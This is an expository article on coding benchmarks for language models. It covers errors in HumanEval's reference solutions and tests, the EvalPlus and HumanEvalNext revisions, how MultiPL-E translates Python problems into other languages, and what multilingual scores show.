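Problem 124 asks whether a string is a valid date written as month, day and year. For the months with 30 days, the original reference uses this condition to reject a date:

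```python
if month in [4,6,9,11] and day < 1 or day > 30:
```

Python applies `and` before `or`, so the line rejects a date if it is in one of those four months and has a day below 1, or if it has a day above 30 in any month. The reference therefore treats 31 December 1999 as invalid. Putting brackets around `day < 1 or day > 30` fixes the error.

None of the original tests caught the mistake, so a model could copy the bug and still pass. If EvalPlus had taken its expected outputs from the old reference, any correct answer would have failed on that date. Liu and colleagues had replaced the incorrect original solutions for HumanEval+. Koohestani and colleagues, whose benchmark review also produced a revised HumanEval, are therefore wrong about HumanEval+ when they write that the versions with added tests relied on those solutions. The multilingual versions, however, copied the original defects.

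The task statement can be wrong too. Problem 47 asks for the median of a list and gives 15 as the median of −10, 4, 6, 1000, 10 and 20. The correct median is 8, the average of the middle two numbers in sorted order, 6 and 10. Averaging the fourth and fifth numbers instead of the third and fourth gives 15. In December 2023, Koohestani and colleagues asked ChatGPT-3.5 about the task, and it repeated the wrong answer. They suspect that the model had seen the benchmark in training. Two systems are less likely to reach the same wrong number independently than the same right one, but a model that reads the faulty example in its prompt might simply follow it.

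HumanEval+ itself needed correcting after its release. EvalPlus's release notes list fixes to contracts, inputs or reference solutions in several versions, and problem 32 appears in three of them. The problem asks for a zero of a polynomial, a point where its value is 0. A polynomial can have several zeros, so comparing an answer with the reference's output may fail a correct solution. The tests have to check instead that the polynomial is close to 0 at the point returned.

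MBPP+, the project's extension of MBPP, had more serious problems. In April 2024 EvalPlus removed 21 broken tasks, which left 378, and told users to expect scores about 4 points higher. A model that solved 70% of the original 399 tasks and none of those 21 would rise to 73.9%, which suggests that hardly any model had been passing the removed tasks.

Because of corrections like these, scores on HumanEval+ or MBPP+ are comparable only if they come from the same version. The EvalPlus leaderboard states the versions it uses. The version matters most for the highest-scoring models, which may fail fewer than ten problems, so two or three faulty problems can account for a good part of their apparent errors.

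### When the docstring leaves the answer open

Some tests match a correct reference solution but are still unfair because the docstring allows more than one answer. For example, it may not specify whether the input can be negative or how the function should handle errors. Contracts help by excluding inputs the function was never meant to handle, but they can't determine the correct behavior for valid inputs that the docstring doesn't cover.

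Siddiq, Dristi and colleagues (2024), in *The Fault in our Stars*, examined 3,566 prompts from nine code benchmarks and found spelling mistakes, unclear or incorrect descriptions and irrelevant text. They then corrected the Python and Java versions of the HumanEval prompts and tested five models on the original and corrected text. Correcting all the faults could raise scores in Python but made no significant difference in Java. Better wording therefore helps some models on some problems, but poor wording doesn't explain most failures of the models they tested.

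Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, collected a small Claude model's solutions to HumanEval+ and MBPP+ problems and kept the 110 that passed the visible tests but failed the hidden ones. Other models then reviewed this code without seeing the hidden tests. For 57 of the 110 solutions, no reviewer from the first three model families raised an objection. Two model raters judged that, for 44 of those 57, the task statement didn't determine the output the hidden test required.

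If the raters are right, many of these failures are weak evidence about the quality of the code. However, Dong devised this classification after seeing the results, and one of the raters was the AI agent that had run the experiments. The 57 answers are also unusual because they had already passed the visible tests and several rounds of review, which favours problems where reasonable readers disagree with the hidden tests.

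*Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (2026) gives a more favourable view of the benchmark, based on 24 HumanEval problems. Recent leading models failed EvalPlus's tests in 3 to 12% of their attempts, mostly because of ordinary logic errors. In problem 107, for instance, a loop stopped one number too early. The paper describes the problems as well specified because they come with worked examples and assume valid input.

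The two findings are compatible because ambiguity can be rare across HumanEval and still be common among the few answers that pass the visible tests and then fail. The 24 problems also came only from those whose outputs can be compared exactly, which leaves out some of the awkward ones, and none came from MBPP, whose descriptions are a single sentence.

A persistent failure can also come from the models rather than the benchmark. Sharifloo, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *Where Do LLMs Still Struggle?*, ran six models on HumanEval and found that all six solved 113 problems and that problem 132 was the only one none of them solved. The task is to check whether some of the square brackets in a string, kept in order, form a balanced sequence in which one pair encloses another. All six models treated it as the familiar exercise of checking for balanced brackets and stopped too early.

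They found many more ambiguous tasks in BigCodeBench-Hard, a harder set that relies heavily on software libraries. Tests for such tasks can fail a model for following the usual practice. In one task, Claude Sonnet 4 skipped two reserved network addresses, as Python's networking tools conventionally do. The tests required every address, so it failed, while the weaker Llama-3.3-70B passed by following the prompt literally.

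New benchmarks start out with the same faults. *CodeAssay* (2026) reports an audit of 138 draft tasks in which 59 had weak tests, 28 had tests that required unstated behaviour, and 7 had a reference solution that failed or contradicted its tests. The auditors dropped three tasks and repaired the rest before release. HumanEval had no comparable published audit until two years after its release, when it was already the standard benchmark.

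### HumanEvalNext changed the problems as well

Koohestani and colleagues revised all 164 HumanEval problems by hand and called the result HumanEvalNext. They corrected faulty references, spelling and examples, and stated the type of each input and output, which the original did for only the first 30 problems. They added tests for cases such as negative numbers, zero and empty inputs. The number of test assertions rose from 1,325 to 2,551, and the number of problems with fewer than five assertions fell from 34 to 2. They also made many problems harder, partly to counter saturation and leaked answers.

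The revision took more than 100 hours. An independent reviewer then spent 16 hours checking the problem statements, reference solutions and tests. After this review, 1% of the problems were redesigned, 9% got more tests and 15% got minor wording changes. Most benchmarks have had no independent reviewer, but a single reviewer will still share some assumptions with whoever did the revision and miss some errors.

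The scores of ten open models fell sharply. All figures are pass@1 in per cent:

| Model | HumanEval | HumanEval+ | HumanEvalNext |
|---|---|---|---|
| stable-code | 30.72 | 25.60 | 1.83 |
| CodeLlama | 50.60 | 34.10 | 29.88 |
| codegemma | 60.40 | 51.80 | 41.46 |
| starchat2 | 73.80 | 71.30 | 43.29 |
| Artigenz-Coder | 75.60 | 72.60 | 53.66 |
| Magicoder | 76.80 | 71.30 | 53.66 |
| starcoder2 | 77.40 | 60.00 | 43.29 |
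| deepseek-coder | 80.22 | 71.30 | 58.54 |
| CodeQwen1.5 | 87.20 | 45.70 | 10.98 |
| Nxcode-CQ | 87.23 | 83.50 | 51.22 |

The paper's abstract reports an average drop of 31.22 points from HumanEval to HumanEvalNext and 19.94 points from HumanEval+ to HumanEvalNext, though its wording makes it easy to mistake what the second figure measures. The drop from HumanEval to HumanEval+ is the difference between the two, 11.28 points.

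CodeQwen1.5 lost 76 points from HumanEval to HumanEvalNext, which raises the average drop; the median was 26. Koohestani and colleagues suggest that leaked problems may have inflated its original score. But the model had already lost 41.5 points on HumanEval+, which has the same problems with stricter tests. Leaked answers would not explain such a large drop there unless most of those answers were wrong. A mismatch in the prompt or model version seems at least as likely.

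The other rows are also in doubt, because part of each drop may reflect how the models were run. With one answer per problem, every score must be a multiple of 1/164. All the HumanEvalNext scores are, but HumanEval scores such as 30.72 and 80.22 in the first column are not. They must come from a different procedure, perhaps an average over several samples.

Even if the 31-point difference is accurate, it reflects more than wrong answers that HumanEval's tests missed. HumanEval+ gives a better estimate of those, because it leaves the task essentially unchanged and tests the answers more thoroughly. On these models, it accounts for about 11 of the points. The other 20 reflect a mix of further tests, new requirements and harder problems, perhaps partly offset by clearer wording. Separating these effects would require running the new tests on the old problems wherever the requirements had stayed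 the same, and Koohestani and colleagues did not report such a comparison.

Koohestani and colleagues also had an AI agent built on OpenAI's o3-mini produce its own version of HumanEvalNext. Two reviewers compared the versions problem by problem and on average slightly preferred the agent's. Scores depended heavily on who or what had revised the benchmark: the ten models averaged 21.6% on the agent's version and 38.8% on the human one. Koohestani and colleagues take the result as support for automating the work. But the lower score could equally come from false failures, and the reviewers had noticed reference solutions in the agent's version that made unintended assumptions.

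### What a pass on more tests still leaves open

Passing all 764 tests is much better evidence than passing ten, but the tests still cover a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. Even if they were a random sample of the inputs the function receives in use, passing all of them would show, with 95% confidence, only that it fails on less than about 0.4% of such inputs. A bug that appears only for one particular date could easily go undetected. The tests are also not a random sample, because mutation mostly produces variations on the seeds that ChatGPT generated.

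Dong's experiment also found answers that were probably wrong even though they passed every hidden test. The reviewing models had objected to some of the passing answers, and Dong took 20 of these and tried the inputs named in the objections. The answer's output differed from the reference solution's in two cases and matched it on every input in nine. In the other nine, the objection contained no valid input. The two mismatches don't establish which program is right, but they show that the hidden tests missed a difference between the answer and the reference.

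The extra tests in EvalPlus don't show how a function handles input outside its contract, because EvalPlus deliberately excludes such input. They also don't directly measure whether the code is secure or easy to maintain.

A mathematical proof can show that a function is correct for every valid input, but it needs a formal specification, an exact statement of what the function must do, in place of the docstring. *CLEVER* (2025) restated HumanEval problems as specifications in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and some simple-looking exercises turned out to be hard to state or prove. One asks for the nth prime Fibonacci number. Proving that a program always finds one requires knowing that there are infinitely many such numbers, which nobody had proved when *CLEVER* appeared.

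Formal specifications can be wrong in the same ways as tests. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that AI provers exposed errors in 17 *CLEVER* entries. Seven had faulty logic in the specification, four had bugs in the implementation, three lacked a condition on the input, and three were off by one or wrong at a boundary.

*From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026) describes how AI agents have since produced specifications and proofs for all 164 HumanEval problems. All of them passed a final audit by AI after two repairs. This success depended heavily on the agents' tools and guidance. At an earlier stage, the auditors had failed 100 of the 164 in the least successful setup.

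## How MultiPL-E translates Python problems into other languages

HumanEval's unit tests have gaps, but they are easier to translate into another programming language than formal specifications are. A list of numbers, for example, means much the same in JavaScript or Rust as it does in Python. Cassano and colleagues relied on this similarity to build MultiPL-E, which translates Python problems into 18 other languages. The model then has to write its answer in the target language.

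MultiPL-E translates only the function's signature, the types of its inputs and output, the tests, and the comment that describes the task. None of these contains loops, conditions or other general code. The model writes the body of the function, so MultiPL-E doesn't need a translator for arbitrary Python, which would be hard to build.

Each target language has its own translator, and the 18 translators total about 2,400 lines of code. Dynamically typed languages, such as JavaScript, check types only while the program runs. The six shortest translators, at 38 to 50 lines, are all for languages of this kind. Statically typed languages, such as Rust, check types before the program runs and usually require them in the function signature. Their translators have at least 117 lines, and the longest, for Swift, has 479. Each language also needs a script of about 20 lines to run the finished programs.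 Translation by hand, the method used for four languages in the rival set HumanEval-X, has to be repeated for every problem.

A problem can be translated before anyone has solved it. In the project's instructions for adding new problems, Cassano and colleagues give the joke example of finding, for given a, b, c and k, a whole number n greater than k for which aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ. Fermat's Last Theorem rules out any such n above 2 when a, b and c are positive. The translator can still process the problem because the function body is only Python's placeholder `pass` and the two tests use cases where n is 1 or 2.

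MultiPL-E has no reference solutions in the target languages, so there is no known correct Rust program to run the Rust tests on, for example. Cassano and colleagues instead checked the prompts and tests for 23 problems by hand in every language, choosing problems with a wide range of types and awkward values such as empty lists. They also read several of Codex's answers to each problem. These checks covered about one problem in seven and missed some errors. In the release notes for version 0.3.0, Cassano and colleagues report fixing bugs in prompts and tests that had lowered the scores of some statically typed languages. The fixes raised Java's HumanEval score by about 2%.

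### Problem 136 in JavaScript and Rust

Problem 136 is the one that asks for the largest negative and the smallest positive integer in a list, with `None` in place of either one that doesn't exist. The original Python signature gives no types. Cassano and colleagues added types by hand wherever HumanEval lacked them, because the statically typed languages need them. With the function's name shortened to `lsi`, as in their paper, the Python version looks like this:

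```python
def lsi(lst: List[int]) -> Tuple[Optional[int], Optional[int]]:
    # the model writes this part

assert lsi([0]) == (None, None)
assert lsi([2, 4, 1, 3, 5, 7]) == (None, 1)
```

A tuple is a group of values with a fixed length, here a pair. `Optional[int]` means a whole number or `None`.

JavaScript needs no types in the signature, so that part is trivial. The values take more thought. JavaScript has no standard tuple, so the translator turns both lists and tuples into arrays. It turns `None` into `void 0`, a way of writing JavaScript's value for something missing:

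```javascript
function lsi(lst) {
    // the model writes this part
}

assert.deepEqual(lsi([0]), [void 0, void 0]);
assert.deepEqual(lsi([2, 4, 1, 3, 5, 7]), [void 0, 1]);
```

The rules for Rust are in the appendix of the preprint, *A Scalable and Extensible Approach to Benchmarking NL2Code for 18 Programming Languages* (Cassano, Gouwar and colleagues, 2022). A list becomes a `Vec`, a whole number an `isize`, a tuple a Rust tuple, and an optional value an `Option`. Applied to problem 136, and leaving out the lines that start the tests, these rules give:

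```rust
fn lsi(lst: Vec<isize>) -> (Option<isize>, Option<isize>) {
    // the model writes this part
}

assert_eq!(lsi(vec![0]), (None, None));
assert_eq!(lsi(vec![2, 4, 1, 3, 5, 7]), (None, Some(1)));
```

The `Some(1)` in the last line is the main difficulty. Rust requires a wrapper around a value that might be missing, so a bare 1 there wouldn't compile. But the 1 in the input list must stay bare, because its items are never missing. The value alone doesn't determine whether a wrapper is needed, so the translator works through each value piece by piece and tracks the type that the signature requires at each point. Swift and Scala have similar wrappers.

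The translated signature is valid Rust, but a Rust programmer might have written it differently. Rust functions often borrow their input instead of taking ownership of it, which avoids copying the data. Nothing in a Python signature shows when borrowing would be appropriate, so the translator always passes ownership.

### When two values count as equal

Every test depends on Python's `==` to check deep equality, which means comparing two lists item by item, including any lists inside them. In JavaScript, `==` only checks whether two arrays are the same object in memory, so `[1, 2] == [1, 2]` is false. The JavaScript translator therefore uses `deepEqual` from a testing library, and the Perl translator uses `eq_deeply`.

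These substitutes are not equally strict. Node.js's `deepEqual` compares simple values loosely unless its strict mode is on. It would accept `null` where the test expects `void 0`, or the string "1" where it expects the number 1. Python's `==` would reject the string.

R has the opposite problem. The paper prints this R version of the first test for problem 136:

```r
if(!identical(lsi(c(0)), c(NULL, NULL))){
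    quit('no', 1)}
```

In R, `c()` builds a vector, the language's basic sequence of values. R vectors cannot hold `NULL`, so `c(NULL, NULL)` evaluates to a single `NULL` rather than a pair. An R function that returned a list of two `NULL`s, which is closer to the docstring's specification, would fail the test.

R's `identical` also treats the integer 3 and the floating-point number 3 as different values. A plain `3` in R code is floating-point, but R's functions for the length of a vector or a string return integers. A test in the printed form that expected a length of 3 would therefore reject an answer that returned the result of R's length function. At least some correct R programs would fail for this reason, so low scores in R may partly reflect the tests.

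### Types without an exact match

The translator also has to choose between two kinds of sequence in R. An R list, like a Python list, can mix types and contain other lists. R programmers use vectors far more often, but a vector holds only one type of value and cannot be nested. Cassano and colleagues wanted prompts that look like the R code in a model's training data, so their translator uses a vector where the Python type allows it and a list elsewhere. It needs the Python types to do this, even though R doesn't require any.

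Perl has no dedicated Boolean values, so MultiPL-E translates Python's `True` and `False` to 1 and the empty string, the values that Perl's own logical operators return. Perl programmers also commonly return 0 for false, but the tests compare results with `eq_deeply`, which does not treat 0 and the empty string as equal. A generated function that returns 0 for false therefore fails the tests where the translated value is the empty string.

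Bash, the command language of Unix systems, fits the Python problems least well. Its functions have no named inputs, and Bash programs mostly pass text to one another. MultiPL-E therefore turns a list into a string of words separated by spaces, and a dictionary into text in a format like comma-separated values, which a comment in the prompt explains. As a result, solving a simple dictionary problem in Bash also requires splitting up text.

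The translations also change number types. Python integers can grow without limit, while the Java, C++ and Rust versions use fixed-size integers. Python and the Rust version use 64-bit floating-point numbers, but the Java and C++ versions use 32-bit `float`, which is accurate to about seven digits. Rounding could therefore make a correct calculation differ from the exact value a test expects.

MBPP has no type annotations, and adding them by hand to 400 problems would have been slow, so the translator infers them from the tests. In the problem about the smallest missing element, for example, every test passes a list of whole numbers and two more whole numbers and expects a whole number back, so the signature uses those types. The inferred types are only as general as the examples. If a function can return fractions but the expected outputs are all whole, the signature will specify a whole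 number. The model then gets a narrower description of the function than the original gave, though the tests are still fair because they use the same examples.

### Rewording the task statement

The English docstrings contain Python terms, which MultiPL-E replaces using a table with a row for each language. For example, a Python "list" is closest to an array in JavaScript and a vector in Rust. The docstring of problem 95 begins "Given a dictionary, return True if", which becomes "Given a hash, return 1 if" in Perl. The translator does not replace "integer" because problem authors often use it in the mathematical sense. It also keeps mistakes from the original, such as an "is" later in problem 95's docstring that should be "if".

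Many docstrings contain worked examples. Cassano and colleagues put these in doctest format, Python's standard for examples in documentation, in which `>>>` marks a line of code and the next line shows its result. The translator converts the values in each example but keeps Python's `>>>` in every language, including Rust, because many languages have no equivalent.

Some languages need extra lines around the function. The PHP prompt starts with an opening tag, the C++ prompt includes standard libraries, and the Java and C# prompts place the function inside a class. The Java and C# translators also rename functions to follow local conventions. No prompt explicitly asks for a particular language, so a base model must infer the language from the syntax and vocabulary.

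### Compiling, running and stopping

The MultiPL-E harness runs in a container that holds the compilers and interpreters for all the languages. In the project's instructions, Cassano and colleagues run it without network access. The harness compiles each answer if necessary, runs it under a time limit, and records the result. The instructions recommend distinguishing at least four outcomes: success, timeout, syntax error and exception (an error while the program runs). Success usually means that the program ended with exit code 0, so the R test above ends with `quit('no', 1)`, which makes the program exit with code 1 if the values differ.

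Pass or fail results are easier to compare between languages than error types. If a function calls itself endlessly, Python stops it with a specific error message, but Racket lets it run until the time limit, so the same bug counts as a timeout.

Each language also needs its own stop sequences, which the preprint's appendix lists. For Rust, sampling stops at a closing brace at the left margin, which marks the end of the function. For Perl, Ruby and D, the stop sequences include a blank line. Programmers often put blank lines inside a function to separate its steps, but if a model did so in one of these languages, its answer would be cut off there. The Python stop sequences don't include a blank line.

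Stopping at the end of the function also removes any helper that comes after it. Cassano and colleagues print a C# answer that calls an undefined method, `IsPrime`, and classify the error as an undefined reference. But the harness ends a C# answer where the requested method closes. C# lets a method call another one defined further down, so Codex might have defined `IsPrime` next if sampling had continued. The Python rules also cut off unindented helpers that follow the function, so stopping early may lower scores in both languages without clearly favouring either.

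### What MultiPL-E cannot translate

Cassano and colleagues left out three of HumanEval's 164 problems because their prompts contain a complete Python helper function. In the cipher problems, for example, the prompt includes the function that encodes a text, and the model must write the one that decodes it. Translating the helper would require the full Python translator that MultiPL-E was designed to avoid. In two other problems, Cassano and colleagues replaced random test inputs with fixed ones. They compare the other languages with the Python version of the remaining 161 problems. They also used 401 problems from MBPP, less than half of the full set.

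MultiPL-E omits up to five more HumanEval problems for some statically typed languages because those languages have no equivalent of the Python types the problems use. One problem is to extract the integers from a list that may contain values of any type, and Rust has no ordinary type for such a list.

These omissions made little difference to the Python scores in 2022. InCoder's score on the reduced set matched its published score on the original, and CodeGen's was 19.2% instead of 18.3%. The five missing problems could matter more when comparing languages today. Codex scored 45.9% on Python, and dropping any five problems would change that by less than 2 points. A model that solves 153 of the 161 problems scores 95%, and dropping five that it fails would raise its score to 98%.

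MultiPL-E can translate other benchmarks only if every test checks that an output equals a fixed value. The inputs and outputs must also be first-order values, meaning plain data such as numbers, strings, lists and dictionaries, but not functions. MultiPL-E therefore could not translate tests for a sorting function that takes a comparison function as an input, although a model's answer may use such functions internally. It also could not translate a test that accepts any of several right answers, such as a check for the zeros of a polynomial.

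MultiPL-E does not translate problems into C or SQL, though both are common languages. Unlike C++, C has no list or dictionary in its standard library, so each prompt would have to use one of several competing libraries, and scores would depend heavily on the choice. SQL, the language of database queries, describes tables and the relations between them instead of functions. The method also can't handle configuration files, because they contain no function to call.

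### Languages and prompts added since 2022

According to the repository's release notes, Cassano and colleagues added OCaml and MATLAB in version 0.4.0, and Luau, Elixir, Lean, Coq and Dafny in version 0.5.0. Lean, Coq and Dafny are languages for writing programs or mathematics together with proofs that a computer can check. The team published new languages in the dataset with version 3.0 but held back Lean, Coq, Dafny, Luau and MATLAB.

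Version 0.5.0 also added prompts for models that follow instructions. The project has kept correcting prompts and tests, so MultiPL-E scores, like HumanEval+ scores, are comparable only within one version. The project's page now recommends a newer multilingual benchmark, Ag-LiveCodeBench-X, for users who want harder problems.

### How much the translation choices matter

Every translator involves dozens of small decisions that another team could reasonably have made differently. Cassano and colleagues tested some of them by changing the prompts and rerunning Codex, in a newer version than the original HumanEval paper used, on the translated HumanEval problems.

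The broadest experiment covered all the languages and compared four versions of the prompt. The first kept the docstring's original Python examples and terms. The second translated the examples but not the terms. The third, the standard MultiPL-E prompt, translated both. The fourth removed the examples and kept the Python terms.

Removing the examples had the largest effect, lowering the odds of passing (the chance of passing divided by the chance of failing) by about 30% compared with prompts in which only the examples were translated. Translating the examples from Python into the target language made no significant difference overall. Replacing Python terms raised the odds by about 4%. Cassano and colleagues call this effect small but reliable, but the evidence is not strong because the p-value was 0.03 and they made several comparisons.

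The averages hide large differences between languages. Estimates in the preprint's appendix imply that the standard, fully translated prompt raised Codex's odds of passing by about 70% in Perl and Bash and by more than 50% in Swift, compared with the original docstring. It made almost no difference in JavaScript and R, and it lowered the odds by about a tenth in D. The gain in Perl is consistent with the language's unusual values for true and false, 1 and an empty string, which only the reworded docstring specifies.

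The appendix's margins of error for these single-language figures are too small, because the calculation assumes that a change to the prompt affects every problem equally. The differences between Perl and JavaScript are big enough that this probably doesn't change the overall pattern.

The other experiments changed one detail at a time in a few languages:

| Language | Change to the prompt | Change in Codex's pass@1, in points |
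|---|---|---|
| Perl | Inputs not named | −8 |
| D | Language named explicitly | −5 |
| PHP | Multi-line instead of single-line comments | −3.1 |
| TypeScript | Every type replaced with `Any` | −2.5 |
| R | Language named explicitly | −2 |
| Racket | Multi-line instead of single-line comments | +1.9 |
| Racket | Language named explicitly | +2 |

Perl's large drop comes from leaving out the line that the translator adds to name a function's inputs. A traditional Perl function receives all its inputs in one unnamed array, so without that line Codex had to infer their number and order from the description and examples.

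TypeScript is JavaScript with types, and its type `Any` accepts every value. Replacing the precise types with `Any` lowered the score, but removing type annotations from Python had no significant effect, so types may not help the model understand the task in general. Cassano and colleagues suggest that TypeScript code in the training data normally has precise types, so a prompt without them is unusual. They also ran the TypeScript answers without checking types first, and the score hardly changed, so most of the programs that the type checker rejected would have failed the tests anyway.

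The comment experiment is harder to explain. Single-line comments are the usual style in both PHP and Racket, but scores were higher with them only in PHP. Naming the language also had mixed results. It helped slightly in Racket, where Cassano and colleagues had found about 600 answers that drifted into web pages or Markdown, a text-formatting syntax. They suspect that the first line of a Racket file, `#lang racket`, looks too much like a Markdown heading. Scores in D and R were lower when the prompt named the language, and Cassano and colleagues call the experiment inconclusive.

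Several of these effects are as large as the gaps between languages that people might want to interpret. Codex scored 2.3 points higher in JavaScript than in Python, a difference that was not statistically significant, and using a different comment style changed the PHP score by more than 2.3 points. Python also has the advantage of using the prompts that OpenAI's staff wrote, while every other language gets an automatic adaptation. The sampling temperatures came from earlier experiments on Python and may not suit the other languages.

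Comparing two models in the same language is safer, since both get the same prompts and tests, but the choice of prompt can still favour one of them. When Cassano and colleagues removed the examples from the docstrings, Codex did worse but InCoder did slightly better, though InCoder passed so few tests that its result may not mean much.

The sizes of these effects were measured on Codex in 2022. A current model explicitly asked for a Perl function may handle unnamed inputs much better. But a stronger model doesn't overcome faults in the tests. An R answer that returns an integer where the test expects a floating-point number fails however good the model is. So as scores approach 100%, a gap between two languages is more likely to come from the translation.

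## What translated benchmarks show about other languages, and what they miss

Cassano and colleagues built MultiPL-E to find out whether models that wrote good Python could also write other languages. For eight of its languages, no earlier study had measured how well models generate code.

### The results in 2022

Cassano and colleagues ran InCoder (6.7 billion parameters), CodeGen (16.1 billion parameters) and a newer version of Codex. They drew 200 samples per problem and calculated pass@1 at temperature 0.2.

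On HumanEval, Codex's scores in JavaScript, C++, Scala and TypeScript did not differ reliably from its 45.9% in Python. It also scored above 40% in Java, PHP, Ruby, Rust and Lua. Lua ranked ninth among Codex's languages, which was surprising because it accounted for only 0.2% of GitHub activity.

This near-equality didn't hold on MBPP, where Codex scored 60.3% in Python and significantly lower in every other language.

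On average, all three models did best in the most common languages, and the mix of training data seems to explain much of the pattern. CodeGen, whose last stage of training used six languages, scored best in the five that MultiPL-E includes and almost as well in TypeScript, which is close to JavaScript. About a third of InCoder's GitHub code was Python, and on HumanEval it did better in Python than in any other language.

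Cassano and colleagues found no overall difference in Codex's performance between statically and dynamically typed languages on either HumanEval (p = 0.33) or MBPP (p = 0.23). This is only weak evidence that typing makes no difference, because the comparison could easily miss a moderate effect. Each group has only about nine languages, and the groups also differ in popularity and in other ways.

### The gap between common and rare languages since then

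Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota (2026), in *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?*, compared nine languages on the same problems. They took seven from MultiPL-E and translated the problems into two new languages, Gleam and MoonBit, whose first stable versions appeared in 2024. They also built a harder set, McEval-Hard, with 227 problems in all nine languages. They ran each of four models ten times. These are the pass@1 scores for two of them, in per cent:

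| Language | Public GitHub repositories | GPT-4o, HumanEval | o3-mini, HumanEval | o3-mini, McEval-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 21,500,000 | 91 | 97 | 89 |
| Java | 18,700,000 | 84 | 93 | 86 |
| R | 981,000 | 64 | 74 | 80 |
| Lua | 517,000 | 82 | 84 | 69 |
| Haskell | 155,000 | 64 | 87 | 84 |
| Julia | 81,000 | 72 | 84 | 73 |
| Racket | 22,200 | 60 | 80 | 52 |
| Gleam | 2,900 | 8 | 5 | 0 |
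| MoonBit | 400 | 13 | 7 | 1 |

On HumanEval, GPT-4o averaged 19 points lower in the five less common languages, including R and Racket, than in Python and Java. For o3-mini the gap was 13 points. Both models are now old, and a current one would probably have a smaller gap.

In Gleam and MoonBit, about two thirds of GPT-4o's failures were syntax errors, compared with less than a tenth in most of the other languages. Its few successes were mostly on trivial problems, such as computing the volume of a cube, where the body of the MoonBit function is the same line as in Java. *CangjieBench* (2026), a set of 248 tasks in another recent language, points out that languages usually called low-resource, such as Lua and R, have long histories and still appear in training data. Scores in those languages are therefore a poor guide to how well a model will do in a language that barely appears in its training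 data.

Popularity alone doesn't determine how well models score in a language. Lua has about half as many repositories as R, but the models scored higher in Lua in 11 of 12 comparisons. Giagnorio and colleagues suggest that Lua's similarity to Python helps.

Faulty tests may also have lowered R's scores. MultiPL-E's R tests can reject a correct answer that returns an integer, and the R versions of HumanEval and MBPP came from MultiPL-E. For McEval-Hard, Giagnorio and colleagues instead had ChatGPT draft the tests and then checked them by hand. On this harder set, o3-mini's score fell in every language except R, where it rose by 6 points. GPT-4o's score fell in R, but by less than in any of the other six established languages. Faulty tests would produce this pattern, but the two sets contain different problems, so it doesn't prove that the tests are at fault.

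The gap between Python and other languages has almost closed for some models but is very large for others. In *Multi-LCB*, Ivanova, Zadorozhny and colleagues (2026) ran 24 open models on recent programming-contest problems in 12 languages. The average score was 48% in Python, about 44% in Java and C++, and under 29% in Scala. But GPT-OSS-120B, at its medium reasoning setting, scored between 66% and 72% in ten of the 12 languages, while OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B scored 64% in Python and 3% in Rust. A good Python score therefore doesn't guarantee a good score in other languages, and an average over models hides how much the results depend on each model's training.

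Some of these gaps can't come from a model not knowing the language. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B scored 29% in TypeScript and 6% in JavaScript, although TypeScript is JavaScript with types added. The likeliest explanation for this gap seems to be the test format. Every program in Multi-LCB has to read its input as text and print its answer, and Ivanova and colleagues warn that models can fail because of this format rather than the problem itself.

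### Unfamiliar languages with and without tools

Function-level benchmarks also make unfamiliar languages look harder than they are for a model that can run its code. Sharma and Chopra (2026) wrote 80 short problems for *EsoLang-Bench* and posed them in five esoteric languages, all designed to be awkward. The best models solved all 80 problems in Python and JavaScript. In the esoteric languages, no model got above 11.2%, even with the documentation in the prompt and, in some runs, up to five rounds of error messages. In Brainfuck, which has only eight commands, GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting solved 2 of the 80 problems with one attempt and no examples.

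In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) then gave models the same problems in four of the languages, this time as coding agents. The agents could edit files, run programs any number of times, and submit up to three answers per problem. GPT-5.4 now solved 79 of the 80 Brainfuck problems, mostly by writing Python programs that generated the Brainfuck code. When Sharma and colleagues forbade this, it solved 29.

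The tools didn't help every model. Across the four languages, GPT-5.4 averaged 99.7%, Claude Opus 4.6 86.9% and Kimi K2.5 11.3%. Esoteric languages are also hard for people, so the results don't separate the effect of scarce training data from that of the languages' difficulty. They do show that a model can score low when it gives a single untested answer and nearly perfectly when it can experiment.

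### Other ways to build a multilingual set

HumanEval-X relies on human translators. The survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) lists it as 820 tasks, with all 164 problems in each of Python, C++, Java, JavaScript and Go. A person can translate the helper functions that MultiPL-E has to leave out and choose a signature that looks natural in the target language, but has to repeat the work for each new language.

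Amazon's MBXP translates MBPP with an automatic converter, as MultiPL-E does. It covers 13 languages, and the same project produced a Multilingual HumanEval. Cassano and colleagues list several differences from their own method, MultiPL-E. MBXP's prompts include the tests used to judge the answer, as the original MBPP's did. MBXP also uses catch-all types such as `Object` in Java where MultiPL-E infers more precise ones. Cassano and colleagues have an interest in the comparison because the two projects were rivals, but the difference in prompts is enough to make scores on the two translations of MBPP not comparable.

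Other projects vary the human language of the task statement. HumanEval-XL (Peng, Chai and Li, 2024) combines 80 problems with 23 human languages and 12 programming languages, for 22,080 prompts. mHumanEval covers more than 200 human languages, mostly by machine translation, with expert translations for 15 of them. These benchmarks can show whether a model handles prompts in Swahili as well as prompts in English. However, a mistranslation can change the problem, and the required programs are still those from HumanEval.

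Multi-LCB avoids translating code. Each answer is a complete program that turns input text into output text, so the same tests work for every language, and no translator has to decide how Rust should represent a missing value. Some problems lose their function signatures, and the model has to write code to read the input, which is easier in some languages than in others.

A benchmark can also have separate problems for each language. McEval does this for 40 languages, with about 50 problems in each, of which fewer than ten are hard. Separate problems can be chosen to suit each language, but they make comparisons between languages unreliable. *AutoCodeBench* (Chou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows this with 3,920 model-generated problems, nearly 200 for each of 20 languages. Claude Opus 4 scored 80.3% on the problems in Elixir, a fairly rare language, and 40.3% on those in Python.

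Claude's higher score in Elixir than in Python does not show that it writes better Elixir. To keep the benchmark hard, Chou and colleagues had a weaker model try each problem ten times and removed those it solved every time, including a quarter of the Python problems. As they explain, the weaker model knew rare languages less well, so it failed easy problems in them, and those problems stayed in. The problems are also less native to each language than the benchmark's design suggests. For 14 of the 20 languages, including Elixir, Chou and colleagues adapted problems first written for another language, which in Elixir's case was Python.

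### Problems shaped by Python

Translated benchmarks such as MultiPL-E make it possible to compare a model's results across languages, because every language gets the same tasks. But the tasks come from Python, and none of them requires the features that lead programmers to choose another language.

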